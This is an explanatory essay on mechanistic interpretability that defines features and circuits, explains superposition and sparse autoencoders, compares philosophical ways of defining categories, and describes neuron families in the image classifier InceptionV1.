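# How features and circuits in neural networks are defined and classified

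## Features, circuits and ways of defining a category

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that studies the numbers inside a trained neural network to try to explain how it computes its outputs. Engineers design the training procedure, but they have to find out afterwards what the network learned. Most of the explanations use the terms "feature" and "circuit". A feature is a property that a network represents internally and may use, such as the presence of a curve in an image or of a bird in a sentence. A circuit is a set of the network's parts, with the connections between them, that carries out a task. Researchers disagree about what counts as a feature or a circuit, and about how to classify them.

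In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Olah (2022) compared mechanistic interpretability to reverse-engineering a compiled computer program. The network's parameters, which are fixed after training, correspond to the program's code, and its activations, which it computes afresh for every input, correspond to the program's memory. To understand the program's instructions, someone inspecting its raw memory must first work out where each variable begins and ends, and features would be the network's equivalent of those variables.

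### Neurons, directions and the residual stream

A neural network consists of layers. A typical layer multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix of parameters and then applies a simple nonlinear function to each result, often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Each unit that produces one of the layer's outputs is a neuron, and its output is called its activation. A layer's activations form a vector, a point in a space with one axis per neuron.

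A direction in that space is also a list of numbers, and reading it from an activation vector means taking a dot product. Suppose a layer has three neurons, with activations $h = (3, 1, 2)$ on the word "sparrow", and suppose the direction $\phi = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$ goes with birds. Then

$$\phi \cdot h = 0.6 \times 3 + 0.8 \times 1 + 0 \times 2 = 2.6.$$

On the word "gravel" the activations might be $(0.5, 0, 4)$, which gives a reading of 0.3. The third neuron's activation doesn't affect the reading. A researcher can also change the activations along the direction. Adding $2\phi$ to the "sparrow" vector gives $(4.2, 2.6, 2)$ and raises the reading to 4.6. A single neuron is a special case, a direction with a 1 in one place and zeros elsewhere.

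The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that networks encode features as directions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, treats it as a useful approximation with known counterexamples.

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector for each one, the residual stream. Its layers add to this vector and never replace it. Leaving out some rescaling, layer $\ell$ computes

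$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a block of ordinary neurons that works on each token position separately. Every component only adds to the residual stream, so the stream at any depth equals the token's starting vector plus everything the components have added so far. This lets researchers study each component's contribution.

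Attention heads move information from one token to another. At every position, a head computes a query, a key and a value vector from the stream. It takes the dot product of the current position's query with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, scales the results, and converts them into weights that add up to one. It then uses these weights to sum the values, multiplies the sum by another matrix, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. In "The sparrow folded its", a head that puts most of its weight on "sparrow" could carry bird information to "its", where the model has to predict "wings".

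Only some of these spaces have special axes. An MLP's hidden layer does, because ReLU acts on each axis separately. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls such axes a privileged basis and usually reserves the word "neuron" for them. The residual stream has no privileged basis. One could rotate the whole stream, adjust the surrounding parameters to compensate, and get the same outputs, so there is no reason to expect features to lie along its axes.

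### Why one neuron can respond to several things

Some features have a neuron of their own. Many early neurons in InceptionV1, an image classifier, detect curves. But another neuron in the same classifier fires for both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that fires for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. They make it hard to follow a computation neuron by neuron, because any of several triggers could have made one fire.

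The leading explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that networks represent more features than they have dimensions. A space of $n$ dimensions has only $n$ directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with $n$. Because these directions are not exactly perpendicular, an active feature slightly distorts the readings along other directions, an effect called interference. If features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, interference seldom does much harm.

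Elhage and colleagues demonstrated the effect in a network small enough to draw. It has to squeeze five features $x$ into a two-dimensional vector $h$ and then recover them:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b).$$

Training penalises the squared error, more heavily for the features that the researchers marked as important. When the features were dense, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity it stored four, as two pairs of opposite arrows. At 90% it stored all five, with the arrows pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon. Neighbouring arrows are then 72 degrees apart, and the cosine of 72 degrees is about 0.31, so if the arrows have length 1, a feature of strength 1 causes a false reading of about 0.31 on each neighbour. A negative $b$ can push these readings below zero, and ReLU then sets them to zero.

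So superposition can happen, but it is less certain that it explains the polysemantic neurons of large language models, and Barez and colleagues still call it a hypothesis. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, list two other possible explanations. Features might be at right angles to each other but not aligned with the neurons' axes, or noise during training might spread one feature redundantly over several neurons.

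Bricken and colleagues give another cause of polysemanticity. In their example, a single neuron is either on or off, and there are four equally common features that never occur together and are each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the model predicts that feature's token perfectly and otherwise assigns equal probability to the other three tokens. Its average loss is $\frac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If the neuron fires for two features, the model always assigns equal probability to two tokens, and the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron, even though the example involves no superposition.

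### Sparse autoencoders

If features lie along overlapping directions, researchers need a way to find those directions without knowing beforehand what they mean. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the usual tool. It is a small separate network that learns to rewrite an activation vector $x$ as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Its encoder computes a strength for every entry, or latent:

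$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big)_i.$$

Its decoder multiplies each latent's direction $d_i$, a vector of length 1, by that strength and adds up the results:

$$\hat{x} = b_d + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i.$$

Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\Big].$$

The first term penalizes poor reconstruction, and the second penalizes activity so that most latents stay at zero on any given input. $\lambda$ sets the relative weight of the two terms. Counting the active latents would be a more direct penalty, but the count has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent can't minimize it. Fixing the length of $d_i$ prevents the SAE from reducing the penalty by halving every strength and doubling the length of every $d_i$, which would leave just as many latents active. The penalty also lowers the strengths of latents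 that should be strong. Later designs such as the top-k SAE avoid this by keeping the $k$ largest strengths and setting the rest to zero.

Bricken and colleagues applied the method to a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons, using 8 billion activation vectors. Researchers choose the size of the dictionary, and theirs ranged from 512 to 131,072 latents. They studied one with 4,096 latents most closely. They found no single satisfactory measure of success, and relied on reading examples, how often latents fired, reconstruction error and toy models with known answers.

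Many papers call latents "features", which assumes that the model uses them. This assumption needs evidence, because an SAE learns from activations alone and a latent could reflect a regularity in the text that the model never uses. The standard check is ablation, in which the researcher removes or overwrites a component's activity and looks at what changes in the output. To ablate a latent, Bricken and colleagues ran the model up to the layer in question, set the latent's strength to zero and ran the rest of the model. If the probability of "wings" falls when a bird latent is set to zero, the latent was contributing to that prediction. A null result is harder to interpret, because other components may make up for the loss.

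### Circuits

Researchers treat the network's computation as a graph without loops. The nodes are either components, such as attention heads and MLP layers, or features, and the arrows show how information flows between them. A circuit is a part of that graph whose nodes together produce some behaviour, for instance the head that carries bird information to "its" plus whatever turns that information into a higher probability for "wings". Barez and colleagues distinguish two lines of work. In one, researchers look for the smallest set of heads and layers that reproduces a capability across a dataset of prompts. In the other, they trace how features lead to a single output on a single prompt, which supports a much narrower claim. Much of the evidence again comes from ablation, though researchers disagree about how closely a circuit must match the full model.

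### What a feature is, and which features there are

Arguments about features often mix the question of what a feature is with the question of which features a network has and what kinds they fall into. Ornithologists face the same two questions when they ask what makes a population a species and how many species of sparrow there are. The number of species depends on what counts as a species, but people can keep useful lists for a long time without agreeing on a definition.

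On the first question, researchers use the word "feature" loosely. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists single neurons, linear directions, entries in an SAE's dictionary and nodes in a circuit as things that researchers have called features. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point to a further ambiguity, between the vehicle of a representation and its content, which is a standard distinction in philosophy. The vehicle is the internal item that does the representing, here the direction $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$, and the content is what that item stands for, here birds. Testing whether a model represents birds at all, which is a question about content, requires different experiments from testing whether it does so with one neuron or with a slanted direction, which is a question about vehicles.

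A list of a model's circuits establishes what kinds of circuit there are only for readers who already accept its entries as circuits. The same difficulty arises with features, for example in a catalogue of 4,096 labelled latents.

### Ways to define a bird

The oldest way to define a category is by rule, with conditions that every member meets and nothing else does. The stock example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) is the bachelor, defined as an unmarried man. The rule "an animal with feathers" separates living birds from all other living animals, but it fails for extinct animals, because palaeontologists have found feathered dinosaurs that few of them would call birds.

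A good rule is useful because people can use the same conditions to teach the category to a newcomer, sort new cases and settle what the word refers to. But few rules are uncontroversial. In 1963 Edmund Gettier challenged the definition of knowledge as justified true belief, and philosophers have not agreed on a replacement. Mathematical terms are easier to define with a rule. For example, Elhage and colleagues say that a linear representation exhibits superposition if the matrix $W^{\top}W$ is not invertible, which is always true when there are more features than dimensions.

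A definition by score uses a measured quantity and a threshold. For example, an animal could get one point each for having feathers, having a beak, laying eggs, flying and singing, and count as a bird if it scores at least three. A robin scores five. A penguin scores three, for feathers, beak and eggs, but so does a cricket that flies, sings and lays eggs, so no threshold includes the penguin and excludes the cricket. Anyone can repeat the measurement, but someone has to choose the traits and the threshold.

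Definitions that look like rules can also depend on scores of this sort. Two directions are "almost" at right angles if the cosine of the angle between them is below some small threshold, which geometry does not determine. Barez and colleagues define a polysemantic neuron as one whose activations are large for two distinct concepts and whose manipulation changes behaviour associated with both. They do not specify how large the activations must be, and someone has to judge whether two concepts are distinct.

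Ludwig Wittgenstein doubted that concepts need a closed list of conditions. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998), he suggested that a word can apply to things because of family resemblances among them, just as cousins can resemble one another without all sharing any one trait. Eleanor Rosch developed this idea in experimental psychology in the 1970s, proposing that people categorise by prototypes, which are sets of properties that members typically have. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of a penguin, which does not fly but has enough of the typical properties to count as a bird, though an atypical one. People are slower and less accurate with such atypical members, which is compatible with the rule theory but not explained by it.

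Defining a category by prototypes, or typical examples, is similar to defining it by a score, since psychologists often model likeness as a count of shared properties. The difference is that with prototypes, nobody has fixed the properties or the cut-off in advance. Likeness can also be misleading. If surgeons made a dog look like a raccoon, most people, including children, would say it was still a dog.

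Biologists use examples for a different purpose, to fix which species a name refers to. When a zoologist names a new species of sparrow, one preserved bird in a museum normally becomes the type specimen, and the name permanently belongs to whatever species that bird is a member of. Despite its name, the type specimen need not be typical, and it may be immature, faded or unusually small. If later zoologists split the species in two, the half that includes the specimen keeps the old name. The specimen doesn't set the boundary of the species, which zoologists determine through further research.

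None of this explains why feathers, beaks, wings and light bones occur together. Richard Boyd's account of natural kinds includes the explanation in the definition. As summarised in *From Checklists to Clusters* (2025), a kind is a set of properties that tend to occur together because causal mechanisms keep them together, and its boundary may be fuzzy. For birds, the main mechanism is common descent. This excludes the cricket, whose three points don't come from the ancestry that gave the penguin its three. Some cases are still unclear, such as hybrids between species.

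Natural kinds support predictions. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Natural Kinds*, "dog" and "water" are useful categories because each corresponds to a cluster of properties, whereas "round and green things" share only their shape and color. A zoologist who has dissected thirty species of bird has good grounds for predictions about the thirty-first.

Things grouped under one name can have different causes. *Natural Kinds* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) gives the example of jade, which looks like one mineral but is two. Polysemantic neurons may be a similar case. Bricken and colleagues trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, and still found polysemantic neurons. If polysemanticity has several causes, a remedy for one may not work on the others.

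Philosophers also dispute whether nature supplies the boundaries between categories. Conventionalists hold that every classification reflects human interests. John Dupré takes a middle position, that the world contains many real groupings which cut across each other. Florists count the calla lily as a lily and botanists don't, and on Dupré's view neither group is mistaken. Williams and colleagues similarly doubt that a neural network has one true decomposition. They suggest that the best way to divide it up may depend on whether the aim is to control its outputs or to detect deception.

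### Specificity and sensitivity

Whatever defines the category, a researcher who believes that a neuron or latent detects it has to count the detector's mistakes. Suppose a bird detector runs on 1,000 photographs, 120 of which show a bird.

| | Bird | No bird | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector fires | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Detector does not fire | 48 | 872 | 920 |
| Total | 120 | 880 | 1,000 |

Specificity is the share of the detector's firings in which the concept is present, here 72 out of 80, or 90%. Sensitivity is the share of cases containing the concept in which the detector fires, here 72 out of 120, or 60%. Bricken and colleagues use the terms this way. In medical statistics, however, specificity is the share of negative cases that a test correctly identifies as negative, which here would be 872 out of 880, or 99%. Specificity in the interpretability sense is called precision elsewhere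 in machine learning.

The gap between 90% and 99% widens when the concept is rarer. If the same 120 bird photographs were among 10,000 and the detector erred at the same rates, it would still fire on 72 of them, but also on about 90 photographs without a bird. Specificity would drop to 44%, while specificity in the medical sense would stay at 99%. Bricken and colleagues put specificity first because it bears on polysemanticity. A latent that fires almost only for birds cannot also fire regularly for Korean text. Raising the activity threshold for firing usually improves specificity but lowers sensitivity.

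Both numbers depend on which photographs the labeler counts as birds. Suppose all eight false alarms are photographs of a wooden decoy duck. If the labeler decides that a decoy counts as a bird, specificity rises from 90% to 100% without any change to the detector.

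## The word "feature": attempts at a definition from 2022 to 2026

Researchers had many examples of features before they had a definition. When Elhage and colleagues tried to define the word in 2022, they started from examples it should cover: neurons that fire for curves, dogs' heads or famous people, and directions in word embeddings (the vectors a language model uses to represent words) that correspond to gender or royalty. They considered three definitions and found problems with all of them.

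### Three working definitions

The broadest definition is that a feature is any function of the input. "Shows a cat" and "shows a car" are then features, but so are their sum and their difference, which look more like mixtures of features. Elhage and colleagues also point out that the properties they had in mind recur across different models, and there is no reason to expect this of arbitrary functions. Under this definition, no neuron would be polysemantic. The neuron that fires for cats' faces and the fronts of cars, for example, would represent the single feature "shows a cat's face or the front of a car".

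A narrower definition limits features to properties that humans can understand. This fits all the examples, but it excludes whatever humans do not understand yet. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts how proteins fold, might rely on a chemical structure that no chemist has described. Under this definition, the structure would become a feature only once a chemist worked it out, even though the network had not changed. A 2026 review, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment*, still defines features as directions in activation space that correspond to interpretable concepts.

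Elhage and colleagues wrote with this definition in mind: a feature is a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network will reliably dedicate a neuron. Curves qualify, because curve detectors appear in many vision models above a certain size. The mixture of cat and car presumably doesn't, since a network with enough neurons would give cats and cars one each. The unknown protein structure could qualify even if no one understands it.

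They call this definition slightly circular, and compare its form to the epsilon-delta definitions of calculus. Written out, it is roughly

$$P \text{ is a feature} \iff \exists N \ \forall n > N: \text{ networks of size } n \text{ reliably have a neuron for } P.$$

The size $N$ can be different for every property, and there may be no size at which all of them have neurons. A network of any size could keep a large fraction of its features in superposition, because there are always less important ones left to represent. The definition works well for curves, which researchers have already seen in dedicated neurons. For a property they have seen only in superposition, as is usual in language models, they have to guess what a network that nobody has trained would do. They also have to assume that neurons are polysemantic because the network lacks room, but Bricken and colleagues found polysemantic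 neurons in models where superposition was impossible.

None of this affected the experiments in the 2022 paper, because the features in its toy networks are numbers that the researchers feed in (five in the pentagon example) and so are already known.

### The strong feature hypothesis

Lewis Smith, a Google DeepMind researcher who trains sparse autoencoders, made the most detailed criticism in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024). He uses "atom" for a direction in activation space and "feature" for whatever the direction stands for, much as philosophers separate vehicle from content. He then distinguishes a weak form of the linear representation hypothesis, in which networks represent some or many of their features as atoms, from a strong form, in which they represent all or nearly all of them that way. He thinks the evidence for the weak form is good, but that more examples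 of features represented as atoms do little to support the strong form, just as a long list of birds that fly does not show that all birds do.

Work on SAEs often adds the assumption that each atom has one meaning, which a human can understand without looking at the rest of the network. This assumption is independent of the strong form, because a network could compute entirely with atoms even if nobody could interpret some of them. If both are true, a large enough catalogue of atoms completely describes the network. Proposals to check every feature for safety rely on something like this.

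Smith doubts that the world divides into basic concepts that a network could represent with one atom each. "Dog" seems basic, but it might also be a compound of all the breeds. If "dog" and "greyhound" are both basic, it is unclear whether a network should have a separate atom for each or treat one as a variation of the other. Smith does accept that an atom can have a clearer meaning than a typical neuron, and that a network might well have an atom for dogs.

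His next objection concerns internal variables that don't describe anything in the input or output. For example, a program that repeats a step ten times usually keeps a counter to track the repetitions, and a network could devote an atom to such a variable. Researchers usually interpret a latent by reading the texts on which it is most active, but for a counter those texts might have nothing in common. Smith does not report finding such a counter. He argues that it would be surprising if every internal variable could be interpreted in terms of inputs and outputs, and that the usual method would miss the ones that can't.

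The method also assumes that a latent means the same thing wherever it fires. Smith, borrowing from Wittgenstein, argues that the meaning of a feature is its use in the network, which could vary from one circuit to another. He studied how Pythia models, a family of small language models, handle relative clauses, as in "the keys that the man lost are". Some latents seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural, but the texts that activated them most strongly across a whole dataset suggested something more specific. A researcher who started from those texts would have labeled the latents more narrowly and could have missed their role in the circuit.

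Researchers also disagree about how many features remain to be found. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah described an SAE that found 13 million latents, including some for neighbourhoods of San Francisco. Anthropic's model Claude also knows about small coffee shops and street intersections there. Olah estimated that each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such places, and inferred that the model has at least a hundred times as many features as the SAE had found. Smith replies that arguments of this kind work only if a model needs an explicit representation of everything it knows. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that a system can instead know something tacitly, through its dispositions to behave, without any part that represents it. For example, the chess program AlphaZero might sensibly prefer one move to another because a search many moves deep gave better results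 for it, but the program may have no part that represents the reasons for the choice. Smith uses this case to show that tacit knowledge is possible, and that features may sometimes be by-products of circuits instead of their building blocks. He doesn't expect to find a literal tree search inside a language model.

Most of these arguments are about what could be inside a network and don't establish what is there. As Smith himself says, they give strong reasons to doubt that a catalogue of features is complete, but little reason to doubt that a particular feature exists. He mentions one testable consequence of the strong form, which is that a wide enough and well-tuned SAE should converge on a fixed set of true features. As far as he knew in 2024, nobody had found evidence of this, even in toy models.

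### Two, four or twenty features

Lawrence Chan, who used to work on mechanistic interpretability, gives an example in which even the question of how many features a layer has lacks a single answer. A network is given pictures of blue eggs, blue cubes, red eggs and red cubes, and has to classify the object in each. Researchers examine one of its layers on twenty pictures.

Suppose the layer's activations are a pair of numbers, the first +1 for red or −1 for blue and the second +1 for a cube or −1 for an egg. A red cube gives $(1, 1)$ and a red egg gives $(1, -1)$. The obvious features are colour and shape, and if the researchers wrote the network by hand, these may be the variables they used. But each kind of object also has its own direction. The direction for red cubes is $(0.71, 0.71)$, which gives a reading of 1.41 on a red cube, 0 on a red egg or a blue cube, and −1.41 on a blue egg.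 ReLU sets the negative reading to zero, which leaves a perfect detector of red cubes. Four features therefore describe the layer as well as two do. In practice the twenty pictures would also differ in small ways, such as how furry or translucent the object looks, and a list of the layer's response to each picture would be a correct description with twenty features.

An SAE might not find colour and shape. Its latents can't have negative strengths, so it would need separate ones for red, blue, cube and egg, and every object would activate two of them at strength 1, for a total of 2. If it instead had one latent for each combination of colour and shape, every object would activate a single latent at strength 1.41. Both dictionaries have four latents and reconstruct the activations perfectly, but the second has a smaller sparsity penalty, so training favours it. Given enough latents, an SAE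 could end up with one for every picture. In a similar example from Smith, with three colours and three shapes, a large dictionary might hold nine latents for the combinations instead of six for the properties. *Methodological disaster zone* makes the general point that even with perfect reconstruction and a fixed level of sparsity, the data do not determine an SAE's features uniquely.

Chan thinks the longer lists can still be useful. Programmers often test software by dividing its inputs into classes that should behave alike. Similarly, if the layer treats all red cubes nearly alike, and does the same for each of the other kinds, researchers can check four cases and skip the rest. When a model has memorised facts, such as the birth dates of celebrities, one feature per fact may be the right level of detail. But the lists can lead to different predictions about new inputs. If the training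 pictures had included no red cubes, a network that computed colour and shape separately might still recognise one, but a list of the three kinds in the training pictures would give no reason to expect that.

His other example is a small network that adds two whole numbers $a$ and $b$ modulo $p$, as a clock adds hours modulo 12. It represents each number as an angle, by means of a sine and a cosine. Adding angles this way requires products, because

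$$\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa \cos wb - \sin wa \sin wb,$$

where $w$ is a multiple of $2\pi/p$. ReLU neurons have no direct way to multiply, so it was unclear what the network's MLP layer was doing.

Chan and his colleagues first ran the layer on every possible input. They argued that multiplying the sines and cosines explained its output well, but they did not explain how it multiplied. After studying other toy networks, Chan guessed that it used the identity

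$$xy = \frac{(x+y)^2}{4} - \frac{(x-y)^2}{4},$$

with the neurons approximating each square by a series of straight segments. In a later paper he and others found a different mechanism. In simplified form, each neuron has a phase $\varphi$ and computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(\cos(wa+\varphi) + \cos(wb+\varphi))$. It then contributes to every candidate answer $c$ with a weight of $\cos(wc + 2\varphi)$. With many neurons at evenly spread phases, the sum of their contributions approximates an integral:

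$$\int_0^{2\pi} \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\cos(wa+\varphi) + \cos(wb+\varphi)\big)\cos(wc+2\varphi)\,d\varphi = \tfrac{4}{3}\left|\cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right| \cos w(a+b-c).$$

The right-hand side is largest when $c$ equals $a+b$ modulo $p$, so the network picks the correct answer.

A list of the layer's features would have changed with each account, from products to squares to points along a curve. The researchers knew the layer's output for every input from the start, but they could not determine from this which list was right. Chan thinks researchers can definitively call features a network's true computational primitives only in toy models trained on algorithmic tasks like this one.

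He therefore treats "feature" as a word for a spectrum that runs from single memorised cases, through classes of inputs that a network handles alike, to the primitives of the computation. In practice, researchers usually use the word for a salient property of the input that the model represents and that they can manipulate to change its behaviour in a sensible way. Chan advises anyone who believes they have found a nonlinear feature to check whether other features would describe the same behaviour. Elhage and colleagues had already noted in 2022 that whether a representation is linear depends on what one takes the features to be.

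### Fluid definitions and sharper ones

Given how much "feature" covers, researchers could leave the definition open or try to tighten it. Elhage and colleagues preferred not to commit to a definition too early, and cited *Proofs and Refutations* by the philosopher Imre Lakatos, in which a class improves its definitions by repeatedly running into counterexamples. The class discusses the theorem that for any polyhedron, the number of corners minus edges plus faces is 2. For a cube, this is 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. A pupil then proposes a cube with a cube-shaped cavity inside, which gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4, and the class has to decide whether to abandon the theorem or change what counts as a polyhedron.

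Olah recommended the same book in the 2024 updates from Anthropic, where he wrote that definitions "can and should change and be fluid in research" and that imperfect theories can still be productive. He had just revised the 2022 paper's definition of a linear representation as one whose features correspond to directions. Olah now thought that this definition confused the claim that every feature is one-dimensional with the claim that features behave linearly, meaning that the vectors of features present together add up and that a more intense feature has a proportionally longer vector. He kept only the second claim, which left room for features that are not single directions.

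Many of the experiments supporting the original hypothesis either read one property from the activations or added one vector to change the model's behaviour. Olah argued that these still supported the revised hypothesis, because a single fixed property corresponds to a direction even if it belongs to a larger feature. Every change of definition requires rechecking the earlier evidence in this way, and readers who miss the change won't know to do so.

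Williams and colleagues argue for sharper terms, taken from the philosophy of mind. They use "representation" to mean an internal component whose function is to carry information about something outside the system and so guide its behaviour. On this view, a direction that correlates with cats represents them only if the network uses it and something determines that it represents cats rather than dogs or cat-shaped things. Philosophers disagree about what determines this. Some point to the information a component carries about the world, and others to a match in structure between the network's activity and the things it represents. Williams and colleagues credit the philosopher Harding with turning some of these criteria into practical tests. Harding concludes that iterative null-space projection, which removes the directions from which a classifier can read a property, cannot separate the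 proposed content from a confounding one.

They also describe a case in which such distinctions changed the experiments. In 2023 two teams reported evidence that they could tell from a language model's activations whether a statement was true, and one team described this as extracting the model's belief. The philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann showed that existing probes generalised poorly, and argued that information counts as a belief only if the system uses it. Marks and Tegmark then built new datasets and intervened on the model's activations to see whether its outputs changed accordingly.

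The philosopher David Chalmers has pointed out that talk of features can also hide differences between kinds of content. A network might represent an object, a property, a relation or a whole proposition, such as that Paris is the capital of France. Philosophers also distinguish a proposition from the attitude a system takes to it, such as belief or intention. The label "house fire" would fit a latent involved in believing that a house is on fire or one involved in intending to set it on fire.

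While some philosophers want to replace the engineers' usage, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) build on it. In their account of understanding in language models, conceptual understanding emerges when a model forms features as directions in latent space. Their account therefore requires the weak form of the linear representation hypothesis, but not the strong one.

Olah and the philosophers disagree less than it may seem, because a team can define "feature" precisely in one paper and change the definition in the next, as long as it tells its readers.

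### Two definitions from 2026

Two papers from 2026 fix a meaning for "feature" in different ways. Researchers have used the word for four things, from neurons to nodes in a circuit, and some papers choose one of them. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026), for example, uses it for a unit of an SAE and treats the relation between such units and human concepts as a separate question. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, point out that researchers can intervene on all four. They prefer a purely geometric definition, in which a feature is any subspace of the space of representations, such as a line or a plane through the origin, and experiments have to determine whether it means anything.

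Barez and colleagues include experimental criteria in their definition of a feature. They first define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that one can identify across different contexts, like "a dog" or "words of praise". People need not have a word for it. A feature associated with a concept is a geometric structure in activation space whose activation is "predictive of, and causally relevant to" the presence or expression of that concept. The structure can be a direction or another shape.

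The difference matters for a well-known result about BERT, a language model from 2018. A linear classifier can read parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from BERT's activations with more than 97% accuracy. Joshi and colleagues cite two later findings that limit what this accuracy shows. Hewitt and Liang showed that similar classifiers could also learn randomly assigned labels. Elazar and colleagues removed the part-of-speech information from the activations and found that BERT predicted words almost as well without it. For Joshi and colleagues, the subspace that the classifier reads is still a feature, but the evidence supports only a correlation with parts of speech. By the definition of Barez and colleagues, the subspace would hardly qualify as a feature for parts of speech, because it predicts them but has little effect on BERT's word predictions.

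This definition also applies differently to the four uses of the word. A neuron or a direction can qualify if it passes both tests. A latent must first be tested by ablation or another intervention, so most latents in a large dictionary are only candidates. A node in a circuit can qualify if it is a latent, but not if it is an attention head, because a head is a component of the network rather than a structure in activation space.

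Some of the earlier objections no longer apply. Deciding what counts as a feature of a network no longer requires imagining a larger one. A protein structure that no chemist has described can be a feature, because concepts need no human description. The survey is not quite consistent on this point, since just before the formal definition it describes features as representations of *human-interpretable* concepts, which would exclude the protein structure. The requirement that a concept be reusable rules out the twenty features in Chan's example that each stand for one picture. A celebrity's birth date still counts as a feature, since many different sentences can mention it.

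The definition sets conditions for being a feature of a given concept but doesn't specify one correct list of concepts, so "dog" and "greyhound" can both be features, and so can "red" and "red cube". Barez and colleagues add that a structure may be only one of several that represent the same concept. For instance, a direction that makes a model refuse requests may be only part of how the model represents refusal. This approach deals with the question of how finely to divide concepts, but it gives no basis for claiming that a catalogue of features is complete.

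The loop counter is still a problem for the definition. A count of repetitions might be a concept in the survey's sense, but a researcher has to think of a concept before testing for it, and nothing in the input would suggest this one. The definition partly accommodates meaning as use, because it requires a feature to affect the model's behaviour. But under the definition a concept should also stay fairly stable across contexts, and Smith doubts that the role of a latent does. The definition doesn't cover tacit knowledge at all, since no particular structure represents it.

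The mixture of cat and car, the first counterexample from 2022, satisfies the rule of Barez and colleagues. Suppose that out of 10,000 photographs, 100 show a cat, another 100 show a car, and a direction fires on exactly those 200. When it fires, the photograph has a 50% chance of showing a cat, compared with 1% overall, so the direction predicts cats. If it is an equal mixture of a cat direction and a car direction, adding it to the activations should also push the output towards cats. It therefore counts as a feature for cats and, by the same reasoning, for cars. To exclude it, Barez and colleagues would have to require a minimum specificity, perhaps 90%, which would make their rule a definition by score.

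## Neuron families and circuit motifs in an image classifier

By 2020, a group at OpenAI had started sorting features into kinds. They were trying to understand the image classifier InceptionV1 by studying its neurons, about 10,000 in all, one at a time. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) explained why this might be worth the effort. If the same features and circuits form in many networks, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of visual features and use it on new models. Otherwise, they would have to choose a few important models and study each separately.

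The researchers' basic unit of classification was the family, a set of features in one layer that detect small variations of the same thing. The standard example is a set of curve detectors that each respond to a different orientation. The researchers didn't specify how small a variation has to be or what makes two things the same, so in practice they judged membership by how closely a feature resembled clear cases.

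### Sorting 1,056 neurons

The team began with the first five layers, which have 1,056 neurons. InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, so it applies each neuron's weights at every position in the image. A curve detector can therefore respond to a curve anywhere, and the team counted it as one neuron.

For each neuron, the researchers looked at photographs that made it fire and at a feature visualisation. An algorithm creates this synthetic image by starting with random noise and adjusting it to make the neuron fire as strongly as possible. The researchers also examined the weights connecting the neuron to the layers before and after it. They spent months on ten curve detectors but only a few minutes on many other neurons.

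The team compared this sorting to the story that Dmitri Mendeleev discovered the periodic table by writing the elements on cards and rearranging them. Some historians doubt the story, but the team's point was that sorting things can be useful before anyone has a theory of why they fall into groups. Biologists, for example, classified species long before genetics or the theory of evolution. The team suspected that some of their families were real, but described many others as categories of convenience or ones in which they had little confidence. They said the families were mainly meant to help researchers find their way around the network.

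Some families have a clear behaviour that their weights explain. Many neurons in the first layer are Gabor filters, which respond to edges at a particular angle and position. A filter for edges that are dark on the left usually has a counterpart, with the opposite weights, for edges that are dark on the right. In the second layer, "complex Gabor" neurons take input from both, so they respond to an edge whichever side is darker. Two layers later, in mixed3a, a black-and-white detector's large weights from colour detectors are almost all negative, so it fires when no colour detector does.

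*High-Low Frequency Detectors* (Schubert, Voss and colleagues, 2021) describes fifteen neurons in mixed3a that respond to fine detail on one side and a smooth area on the other, such as a hummingbird's feathers against a blurred background. All fifteen combine the same two groups of earlier neurons, one for fine textures and one for coarse textures, in different spatial arrangements. Of the twenty neurons in the next layer most strongly connected to them, eight help to detect boundaries. The team was neither expecting nor looking for such a feature, so wishful thinking is a less likely explanation for this family than it would be for a family of dog detectors.

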